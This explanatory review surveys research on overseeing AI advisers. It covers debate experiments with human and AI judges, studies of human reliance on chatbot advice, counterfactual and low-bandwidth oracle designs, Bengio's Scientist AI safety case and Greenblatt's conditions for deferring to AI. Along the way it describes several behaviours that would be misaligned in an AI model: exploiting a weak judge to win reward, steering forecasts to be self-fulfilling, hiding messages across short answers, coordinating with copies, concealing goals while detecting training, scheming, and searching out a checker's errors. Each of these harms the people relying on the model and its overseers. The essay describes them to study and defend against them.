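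The design favoured debate because the judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could supply the missing passage in a form the judges could trust. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, also from 2024, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic problems with no hidden text, using AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it compared less well with judges answering the questions on their own. On questions without a hidden text, debate helped one judge, GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to another, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters.

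Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, in open consultancy, it convinced judges of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. When an opponent argued back, judges noticed wrong choices much more often but also doubted right ones slightly more. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model chooses correctly. On the questions without a hidden text, it did so 84% of the time, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancelled about five points gained on its wrong ones.

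### Debates with human judges

Two later experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and rated their confidence. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds before judging the claim again.

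Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, and each person judged only one question. In both studies, every question had two possible answers:

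| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy didn't. The 16-point gain in the second study looks large partly because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. It finished less than eight points above that level.

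The COVID-19 study shows why a single persuasive adviser is risky. Judges switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued against their wrong answer, and 51% of the time when it argued against their right one. Debate offered some protection among judges with mainstream views, where 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptical judges, the two methods gave similar results, and debate's final advantage of 4.7 points could have been chance.

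Debate had a larger advantage over consultancy among judges who started with low confidence. They were right 76.7% of the time after a debate and 56.4% after a consultancy, compared with 70.7% and 63.4% for judges who started with high confidence.

People's confidence after a debate also gave some indication of whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate, 61% of the verdicts were right. Among the 28% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right.

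Asking several people helped more than asking one. When groups of participants read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, they were right 65.3% of the time. Letting participants discuss the question before voting did not improve accuracy. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could have been chance.

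Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model does not reliably solve the problem. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped AI judges only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

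The debaters in all these experiments were following instructions and had not trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model to win debates about mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it argued alone, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when a critic argued against the model. However, the critic could also learn to exploit the judge unless the researchers restricted what the debaters could do.

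### How much does style matter?

Debate protects people only if they respond more to the evidence than to how a debater presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One model instance accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, heavy emphasis on an early claim or another style designed to exploit a weakness in human judgement. The researchers assigned these styles to the right and wrong sides equally often.

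The styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect would probably be smaller for styles chosen at random, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using such a style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants, so noticing the style may have helped them discount it.

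People were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the difference, but there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so two easier stories could also have produced it.

### The Modulo Research experiments

Most real advisers are right far more than half the time, and their users know it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Modulo Research, tested whether people could improve on an AI model they had been told was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model answered two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar, and got 75% of them right.

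In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a probability that it was right, then questioned GPT-3.5 freely and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a single-round debate.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
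| The model alone | 75% |

The four-point difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, and people in both groups would have done at least as well by asking the model directly and copying its answer.

Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong, but the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. The finding about wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs another test.

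Each participant faced one question on which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. In 40 of those cases, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in several ways, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. So some people can expose a bad answer by questioning the model, but their successes didn't make up for the right answers that others rejected.

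The second experiment, which Recchia and colleagues (2026) made the centre of a revised version, gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

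People with the list were right on 73% of questions and people without it on 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. The list may have failed partly because it was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Participants' belief that the model was usually right also affected how they read the evidence. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant wrote of a wrong answer, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, though a layperson might easily miss such evidence on a specialist question. Their judgement was still of some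 use, because they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the chatbot at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the chatbot. That strategy protects people less as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

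Neither experiment tested a full debate over several rounds. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method of this kind had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model. The studies by Rahman, Carro and their colleagues aren't such tests, because their consultants argued for wrong answers half the time.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think through a question before they can rely on advice, usually by having them commit to an answer first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists it among the methods that get people to consider the evidence for themselves. Committing first gives people their own answer to compare with the advice, so a radiologist who has already noted a fracture will notice when the AI says there isn't one.

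But committing to an answer first is not enough. Everyone in the COVID-19 study recorded an answer before hearing from the consultant, and half of those who were right still switched to a wrong one. The freelancers also committed to an estimate first, but their estimates, averaged on a log-odds scale, assigned the right answer a probability of only about 54%, so most had little reason to trust their own view over the model's. Cognitive forcing should therefore work best for people with relevant knowledge, such as the physicians in an earlier experiment, who diagnosed best when they saw AI advice after making their own first diagnosis.

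### Explanations and sources

Another common proposal is to have the adviser explain its answer, so that people can spot flaws in the reasoning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people and an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with Theta's help. Theta was right on half of them, and its replies came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

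| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided.

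Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't, so they usually missed or disregarded the contradictions. This comparison rests on only three self-contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

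Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also genuine and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a chatbot supplies.

### The Penn State experiment

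An experiment from Penn State University tested whether a checking tool could counter a chatbot's friendly manner. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so. Participants also saw one of four versions of the page:

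- a version with no checking tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to click to continue.

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar say this is because conversation weakened the usual belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. The warning icon was not enough to counter the effect. According to the university's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

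McVerry doesn't say how far trust fell. People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, though that can't explain an effect among those who had to click. The experiment measured how credible people found the answer, not whether they would act on it. A button like this helps only if the system behind it doesn't share the chatbot's mistakes.

### Asking a second chatbot

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people check a chatbot's answers however they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Each person answered six questions, with the chatbot right on three and wrong on three. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but people who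 searched the web did not.

This result is encouraging for second opinions, but the study's design probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers planted the wrong answers, so another chatbot had no particular reason to repeat them. When a chatbot makes a mistake of its own, models from other companies often make it too. The people who sought a second AI opinion may also have differed from the others in ways that made them more accurate.

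### Which disagreements can a layperson settle?

A layperson is most likely to judge correctly when the dispute depends on something they can check themselves, such as whether a quotation appears in a document, what date a policy changed or whether two figures add up. Judges did very well in the 2024 debates about hidden stories, where the disputes were of this kind. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other grounds, such as motive. The first group may simply have been better at solving cases, but a judge could still reasonably ask each instance to name a fact that would show its answer to be wrong, and then check that fact.

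Rival answers are harder to judge when both cite true facts and disagree about what follows from them. Two instances might quote the same contract clause but disagree about whether a court would enforce it. A layperson can confirm the quotation but can't judge the interpretation, and the freelancers' experience suggests that 20 minutes of searching may only make them surer of whichever answer they saw first. Such disputes should go to an expert. If experts would also have to guess, the dispute needs an outside test, such as running the program in question or measuring the disputed quantity in a laboratory.

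Whether to hire an expert also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If a layperson picks the wrong side in 30% of debates, as in the COVID-19 study, an expert who is almost always right is worth hiring once a mistake would cost more than about 3.3 times the expert's fee. A mistake about a drug dose or an asylum decision would easily pass that threshold.

If an instance can't offer anything checkable, that is a good reason to refer the question to an expert. But it is weak evidence that the instance is lying, because some true answers take years of training to understand.

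## Can an adviser be designed to gain nothing by misleading people?

Comparison and debate are meant to catch misleading answers after an adviser gives them. Another approach is to remove the adviser's incentive to mislead, mainly by changing what training rewards.

Rewarding an adviser when its forecasts come true is riskier if people act on those forecasts, because the adviser can then earn its reward by influencing what they do. The method works for weather forecasts, which can't change the weather.

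Suppose an adviser forecasts whether a shaky bank will fail this month. If depositors read that the risk is 10%, they leave their money in, and the risk really is 10%. If they read that it is 98%, they rush to withdraw, and the risk really is 98%. Suppose also that the developer penalises the adviser by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% but only 0.02 for a forecast of 98%, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. An adviser trained to keep its penalty low would therefore do better by forecasting 98% and causing the run.

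Strictly speaking, this isn't deception, because the adviser would present its forecast as true and the forecast would come true. Comparing instances wouldn't expose the problem, because they could all give the same correct forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can predict social events when the prediction affects them.

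Yoshua Bengio, who leads the Scientist AI project, described a worse case in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A system that a developer rewards only for accurate forecasts far into the future might lie now if the lie led people to give it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The two designs in the 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke try to break the link between influence and reward. In the one they call the counterfactual oracle, the adviser answers a question and a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the adviser shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rule is

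reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, o is the forecast, F is what actually happens, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest forecast. The squared penalty, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

With a 1% chance of hiding the answer, the bank example looks like this:

| Forecast | Average penalty if people always read it before scoring | Average penalty if only hidden answers count |
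|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0086 |

When nobody reads the forecast, there is no run and the risk stays at 10%, so a forecast of 98% does badly. The 1% chance makes both penalties smaller but doesn't affect which forecast is better. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects. The reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read an answer, so the adviser has no incentive to influence what happens then.

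The developer still has to choose how often to hide answers. If 1% are hidden, people can read about 9,900 of every 10,000 answers, and the adviser learns from the other 100. Hiding more would speed up learning but leave more people without an answer. In the title of a LessWrong post, Wei Dai equates the design with ordinary supervised learning on a random selection of questions.

### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

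Because the adviser predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, it can be wrong about what happens when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a forecast stayed hidden, the company made its normal profit. If investors saw the forecast, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its error in the visible ones never disappeared. For a company with a normal profit of 6, it would forecast 6, and the company would make 7.8 if investors saw that forecast. The only forecast that would come true after investors read it is 10.5.

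Heitzig considers this a basic flaw. The answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone reading it knows that this is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes a different situation from the one they are in.

For warnings, though, it may be right to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A regulator wants to know what will go wrong if nobody steps in, and hopes that stepping in will make the forecast false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point. It also describes a version in which the answer is hidden only in the adviser's internal model of the world, so people always get an answer. That version depends on the model being right about what would happen if the answer stayed hidden.

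The need for automatic scoring is a more serious limit, because it means the design offers little for questions that people can never check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The adviser has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment and records the result whenever its answer stays hidden. Nobody could score an interpretation of a contract or a claim about the next century this way.

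### Choosing from a short list

Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the adviser choose from a list of options that its users have judged harmless to read. This leaves no room for a persuasive argument. Choosing one of ten options conveys about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10).

Suppose the list names ten companies, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The reward could be

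reward = (number of options − rank) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where rank is the chosen company's actual position at the end of the week. With ten companies, choosing the best performer earns 1, the runner-up earns 8/9, and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward.

That cut-off matters because harmless answers can add up to a harmful message. Six answers, each chosen from a list of ten, can encode any of a million messages. An adviser that cared about its total reward over many questions might use its answers to send a message that its users would never have put on a list.

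The low-bandwidth oracle can't explain its choice or suggest anything its users haven't already thought of. Its answers can also be self-fulfilling, because people read them before the outcome is known. If asked which of ten banks is most likely to fail, it could name the one most likely to collapse after being named. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where the best option would be the same whether or not the adviser answered, such as which of ten compounds will dissolve fastest in a laboratory test.

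This approach also works for some less clear-cut questions if the users plan the scoring carefully. To find the most promising of several research projects, they could fund the adviser's choice and one picked at random, then reward the adviser according to how much better its choice turned out. They can judge the results subjectively.

Limiting an adviser to a short list of answers protects people from manipulation but not from error. A dissident who trusts a one-word answer such as "safe" could still end up back in prison if that answer is wrong.

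### What the designs take for granted

Both designs assume that the adviser pursues only the stated reward, but training doesn't guarantee this. The late version of o3 in the reward-seeking experiments came fairly close, since its behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. But Bengio argues in the same interview that models also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text they learn to imitate. An adviser with such a drive might steer its readers even without a reward for doing so.

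In the counterfactual design, the adviser earns nothing when people read its answer, so it has no reason to mislead them but also no reason to be accurate. It gives readers good answers only because it can't tell which answers will stay hidden, so the random draw should come after the answer. The automated scorer also has to be secure, because an adviser that could tamper with it would have an easier way to earn a reward than forecasting well.

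The hidden cases must also resemble the visible ones, apart from the effect of the answer. People who ask a question and get no reply may act differently than if they had never asked. A regulator who asks for a forecast about a bank and doesn't receive it might send in auditors, and the adviser would then be rewarded for predicting what happens to an audited bank. Users would have to decide in advance what they will do without an answer, and then stick to it.

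### Why several advisers must stay silent together

Asking a second adviser can undo the counterfactual design. Suppose two advisers forecast the bank's fate, each answer has a separate 1% chance of being hidden, and a forecast of failure from either adviser is enough to start a run. When the first adviser's answer is hidden, people still read the second one's 99% of the time. If the first adviser predicts that the second will forecast failure, it should also predict a run in nearly all cases where its own answer counts. Its best forecast is then about 97%, and the same reasoning applies to the second adviser.

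Both advisers would also score better this way, with an average penalty of about 0.03 in the hidden cases, compared with 0.09 if both forecast 10%. Copies that expect each other to make the same decision could therefore settle on predicting a run without communicating.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users never to ask a second oracle a question after the first one's answer has been hidden. If several advisers answer the same question, a single random draw has to decide whether to hide all their answers or none. With two advisers and a separate 1% chance of hiding each answer, both would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions on average, while a single 1% draw would hide both once in 100. People could still compare the answers to the other 99.

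An organisation can easily arrange joint hiding for its own advisers, but arranging it for everyone's is very hard. A finance ministry, for example, can't stop depositors from asking the chatbots on their phones about the same bank.

Low-bandwidth oracles can also be unsafe when used together. Suppose users consider any message of up to five bits safe but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't check either half without the other, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message.

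### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would go further and never learn from the consequences of its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how it would work and why they expect it to be safe. Most of the work takes place at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal.

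Today's models learn to continue human text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. The Scientist AI design would start by changing this training data. A program would relabel nearly all of the text as records of what somebody said, so "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true. Only proofs, measurements and the like would count as facts. A model called the Predictor would then learn to find the explanations that best account for all these records. For the flat-Earth post, it has to give a probability to the explanation that the Earth is flat, but a better explanation is that some groups share false beliefs. A user who asks about the shape of the Earth is asking about the fact, so the Predictor shouldn't answer with what people tend to say.

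The other main requirement is what the paper calls consequence invariance. Developers would train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for anything that happened after it gave an answer. They couldn't even choose between two versions by comparing how well their forecasts did after release. The Predictor would learn from no future outcomes, whereas the counterfactual oracle still learns from them, but only from those its answers couldn't affect.

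Before releasing an answer, separate code would use the Predictor to estimate how much publishing it would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with not publishing it. If the increase was too large, the code would withhold the answer.

The same code would handle self-fulfilling answers. It would look for a forecast that the Predictor still considers correct on the assumption that people read it:

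q = P(event, if we publish q)

In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 98% both pass this test. The code would then choose between them using a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This moves the choice out of the model, where nobody can inspect it, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

Heitzig would instead remove the choice by having the adviser report a set of probabilities that a fixed mathematical rule selects. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, and with no forecast the chance would be 40%. The rule selects the smallest set that stays correct however readers narrow it down, which here contains only values between 10% and 40%. This excludes 80% and 90%, though either forecast would have come true. A more even-handed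 version includes them, but its range of 10% to 90% is too wide to be much use to the founder.

### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit, even with the release check in place. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when untrained networks are grouped by how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

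The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of networks made each given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

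Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the number means very little. One bad habit, such as treating a warm tone as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. The finding that nine models were worth only two independent votes is a good reason to distrust this kind of multiplication.

They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous networks. That is plausible, but nobody can currently calculate C or R. Researchers could show that R isn't small by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is.

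The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors working together. It concerns only harms that require many wrong answers, so it doesn't cover a single misleading reply about a drug dose. In the paper, an "honest" answer is one that reflects the evidence and serves no aim, but it can still be wrong. People could over-trust a Scientist AI as easily as any other adviser, perhaps more easily if its makers advertise it as honest.

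### Progress in 2026

The safety case is a theory paper. It lists what the relabelling program must achieve but doesn't provide the program, and it reports no tests of a trained Predictor. In the 80,000 Hours interview, before the paper came out, Bengio said he planned to train small models from scratch and to retrain existing large ones on relabelled data. Retraining is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to models trained from scratch. He hoped to show that either method makes models more honest without making them less capable.

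LawZero has gained some support since then. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system. Canada and Germany had already named its work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

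### Could a predictor hide a goal?

Consequence invariance partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that an oracle might seek more computing power, because training would never reward the Predictor for acquiring anything. But a network might still develop an aim of its own that happens to produce good predictions on past data.

Bengio and colleagues answer that such a network would have to underestimate harm repeatedly to achieve its goal, and that training penalises those errors. The Predictor can also be made to show its reasoning as a series of plain statements, each with a probability that contributes to the final answer. A made-up justification should therefore produce inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in language, which could stay hidden.

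A network with a hidden aim would also benefit from detecting when it was in training, since it could then behave well until training ended. One of the papers on LawZero's research page suggests that such detection is possible. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish a kind of disturbance that developers have used in training from one that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. These results do not show that the models had hidden aims.

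### Turning an adviser into an agent

Even a perfectly disinterested adviser can become part of an agent. A short program could list possible actions, ask the adviser how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the best one and repeat. Bengio accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that the step after the release check is an agent built from the same Predictor. The Predictor would estimate both the chance of reaching the user's goal and the chance of harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that its researchers are now working on agents and that the safety case doesn't cover them.

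A program that searches for effective actions also tends to find mistakes in whatever checks those actions. If a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a program that tries a thousand different harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio proposes training the planner and the checker together, and rejecting any action whose risk the checker is unsure about. He considers the problem hopeless if someone else trains the planner to defeat the checker.

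The same kind of program could turn an honest predictor into a misleading adviser. A bank that wanted to sell the worse of two funds could write fifty sales pitches, ask the Predictor how likely each one was to persuade a particular customer, and send the one with the highest probability. The customer could be misled even if all fifty probabilities were the Predictor's honest estimates. The release check would stop this only if whoever ran the system had included customers' losses among the harms it checks for.

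## When would it be reasonable to rely on advice nobody can check?

Even an honest predictor will give some answers its readers can't check, such as a forecast for the next century or a proof too long for anyone to follow. Patients are in much the same position when a specialist gives them a diagnosis. Philosophers have long disagreed about how a layperson should treat an expert's testimony, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) extends that debate to AI.

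### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

According to preemptionism, an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons. A patient who accepts that her doctor is better at diagnosis should believe the diagnosis and stop weighing her own hunches. The usual defence is the authority's track record. If the doctor is right more often, mixing in the patient's hunches will tend to make the result worse. On the rival total evidence view, the doctor's word is strong evidence that the patient adds to whatever else she knows.

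The two views often lead to the same action. Suppose an adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, its user is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the adviser will be right on 89% of those. A user who weighs both opinions correctly will therefore side with the adviser every time, as a preemptionist would. But the preemptionist is 95% sure of every answer, while the other user is 98% sure when the two opinions agree and 89% sure when they don't. This difference matters if an 11% chance of error justifies paying for a second opinion and a 5% chance doesn't.

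Lange prefers the total evidence view and thinks AI strengthens the old objections to preemptionism. An authority may have overlooked something the layperson knows, and a system's long run of successes leads people to assume it hasn't. Someone who trusts a bad authority also has trouble correcting that mistake if their own reasons no longer count. Finally, when a system gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it.

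But people may weigh evidence badly. The freelancers in the Modulo Research experiment researched every question and still did no better than GPT-4 alone. Lange concedes that the total evidence view is demanding in practice, and his working rule is simpler. People should defer by default to a system that has proved its superiority in a field, but withhold or reconsider if any of these conditions holds:

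- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference under this rule. Some tools that read medical scans come close, because they do one narrow job and have gone through clinical trials.

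The first condition is a serious obstacle to relying on advice nobody can check. A system can't build a track record on questions whose answers never become known, so those questions always lie outside the field in which it has proved reliable. Anyone who still wants to rely on it needs an argument that its reliability on checkable questions carries over to questions nobody can check.

### Deferring to an adviser with different aims

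Lange's rule is mainly about reliability, but people also take advice from those whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) works out when that is rational. In its model, a person either makes a decision herself or delegates it to an agent. Each would choose the option with the highest expected value by their own beliefs and values, but she is unsure what the agent believes and wants. She should delegate if she expects the result to be better, by her own values, than if she decided herself. Following an adviser's recommendation without checking it amounts to delegating.

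In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. On her own she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob knows one of the amounts that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values and decided for her, he would leave the box closed whenever he knew that the 8 was missing, and her average would rise to 2.33. But half the time, opening the box is worth 4 more to Bob than to Alice, and the rest of the time it is worth 3 less. If he decides for her by his own values, her average drops to 1.92, so his extra information doesn't make up for his different aims.

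An agent may also have options that the person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and information, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including the two best. She averages 0.67 per box and he averages 1.9. Even if Bob kept 1 from each box as a fee, Alice would do better by letting him choose. (The researchers use a score that also counts missed gains against each decision-maker, which doesn't change the verdict in either example.)

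Delegating every possible decision is much harder to justify. If the agent shares the person's values, she must trust its estimates completely:

E(X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

This has to hold for every quantity X and every threshold t. Whenever she learns that the agent's expected value for X is at least t, her own must become at least t too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Once she knows what the agent believes and wants, she has to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, while handing over one kind of decision can make sense with much less.

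This supports relying on an adviser for some subjects and not others. However, the model takes as given Alice's beliefs about the agent's accuracy, aims and reach, which are hard for her to find out when she can't check its answers. Reach can also work against her, because an adviser that is better than any human at persuasion has options she would not want it to use.

### Greenblatt's conditions

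In the 2026 Redwood Research essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a much larger handover. He asks what it would take to leave AI systems virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and choosing a strategy. People couldn't check much of this work. He considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather buy time, but thinks competition may leave no better option.

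He sets three main conditions. The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing their own aims while pretending to cooperate. They must really try to do what people want, even on work that nobody can check. And they must have good judgement on questions where there is little feedback, such as how an AI company should handle the risks from its own models.

Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems that match the best human experts in safety research and behave about as well as a group of fairly virtuous researchers. He would hand the work over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he expects smarter ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

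The target can be this modest because Greenblatt hopes that good advisers would improve their successors. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. To use invented numbers, suppose each generation passes on 80% of its predecessor's flaws. After ten generations, only about 11% of the flaws remain. If each generation instead makes the flaws 20% worse, they are about six times as bad after ten. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to start inside it. If the first systems were good enough, he would put the chance of success above 90%, even with a lead of only a month or so over outside dangers.

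That hope depends on the first systems detecting their own flaws. An adviser that shares a mistaken belief with its trainers has no particular reason to look for the mistake, and its successors could inherit it.

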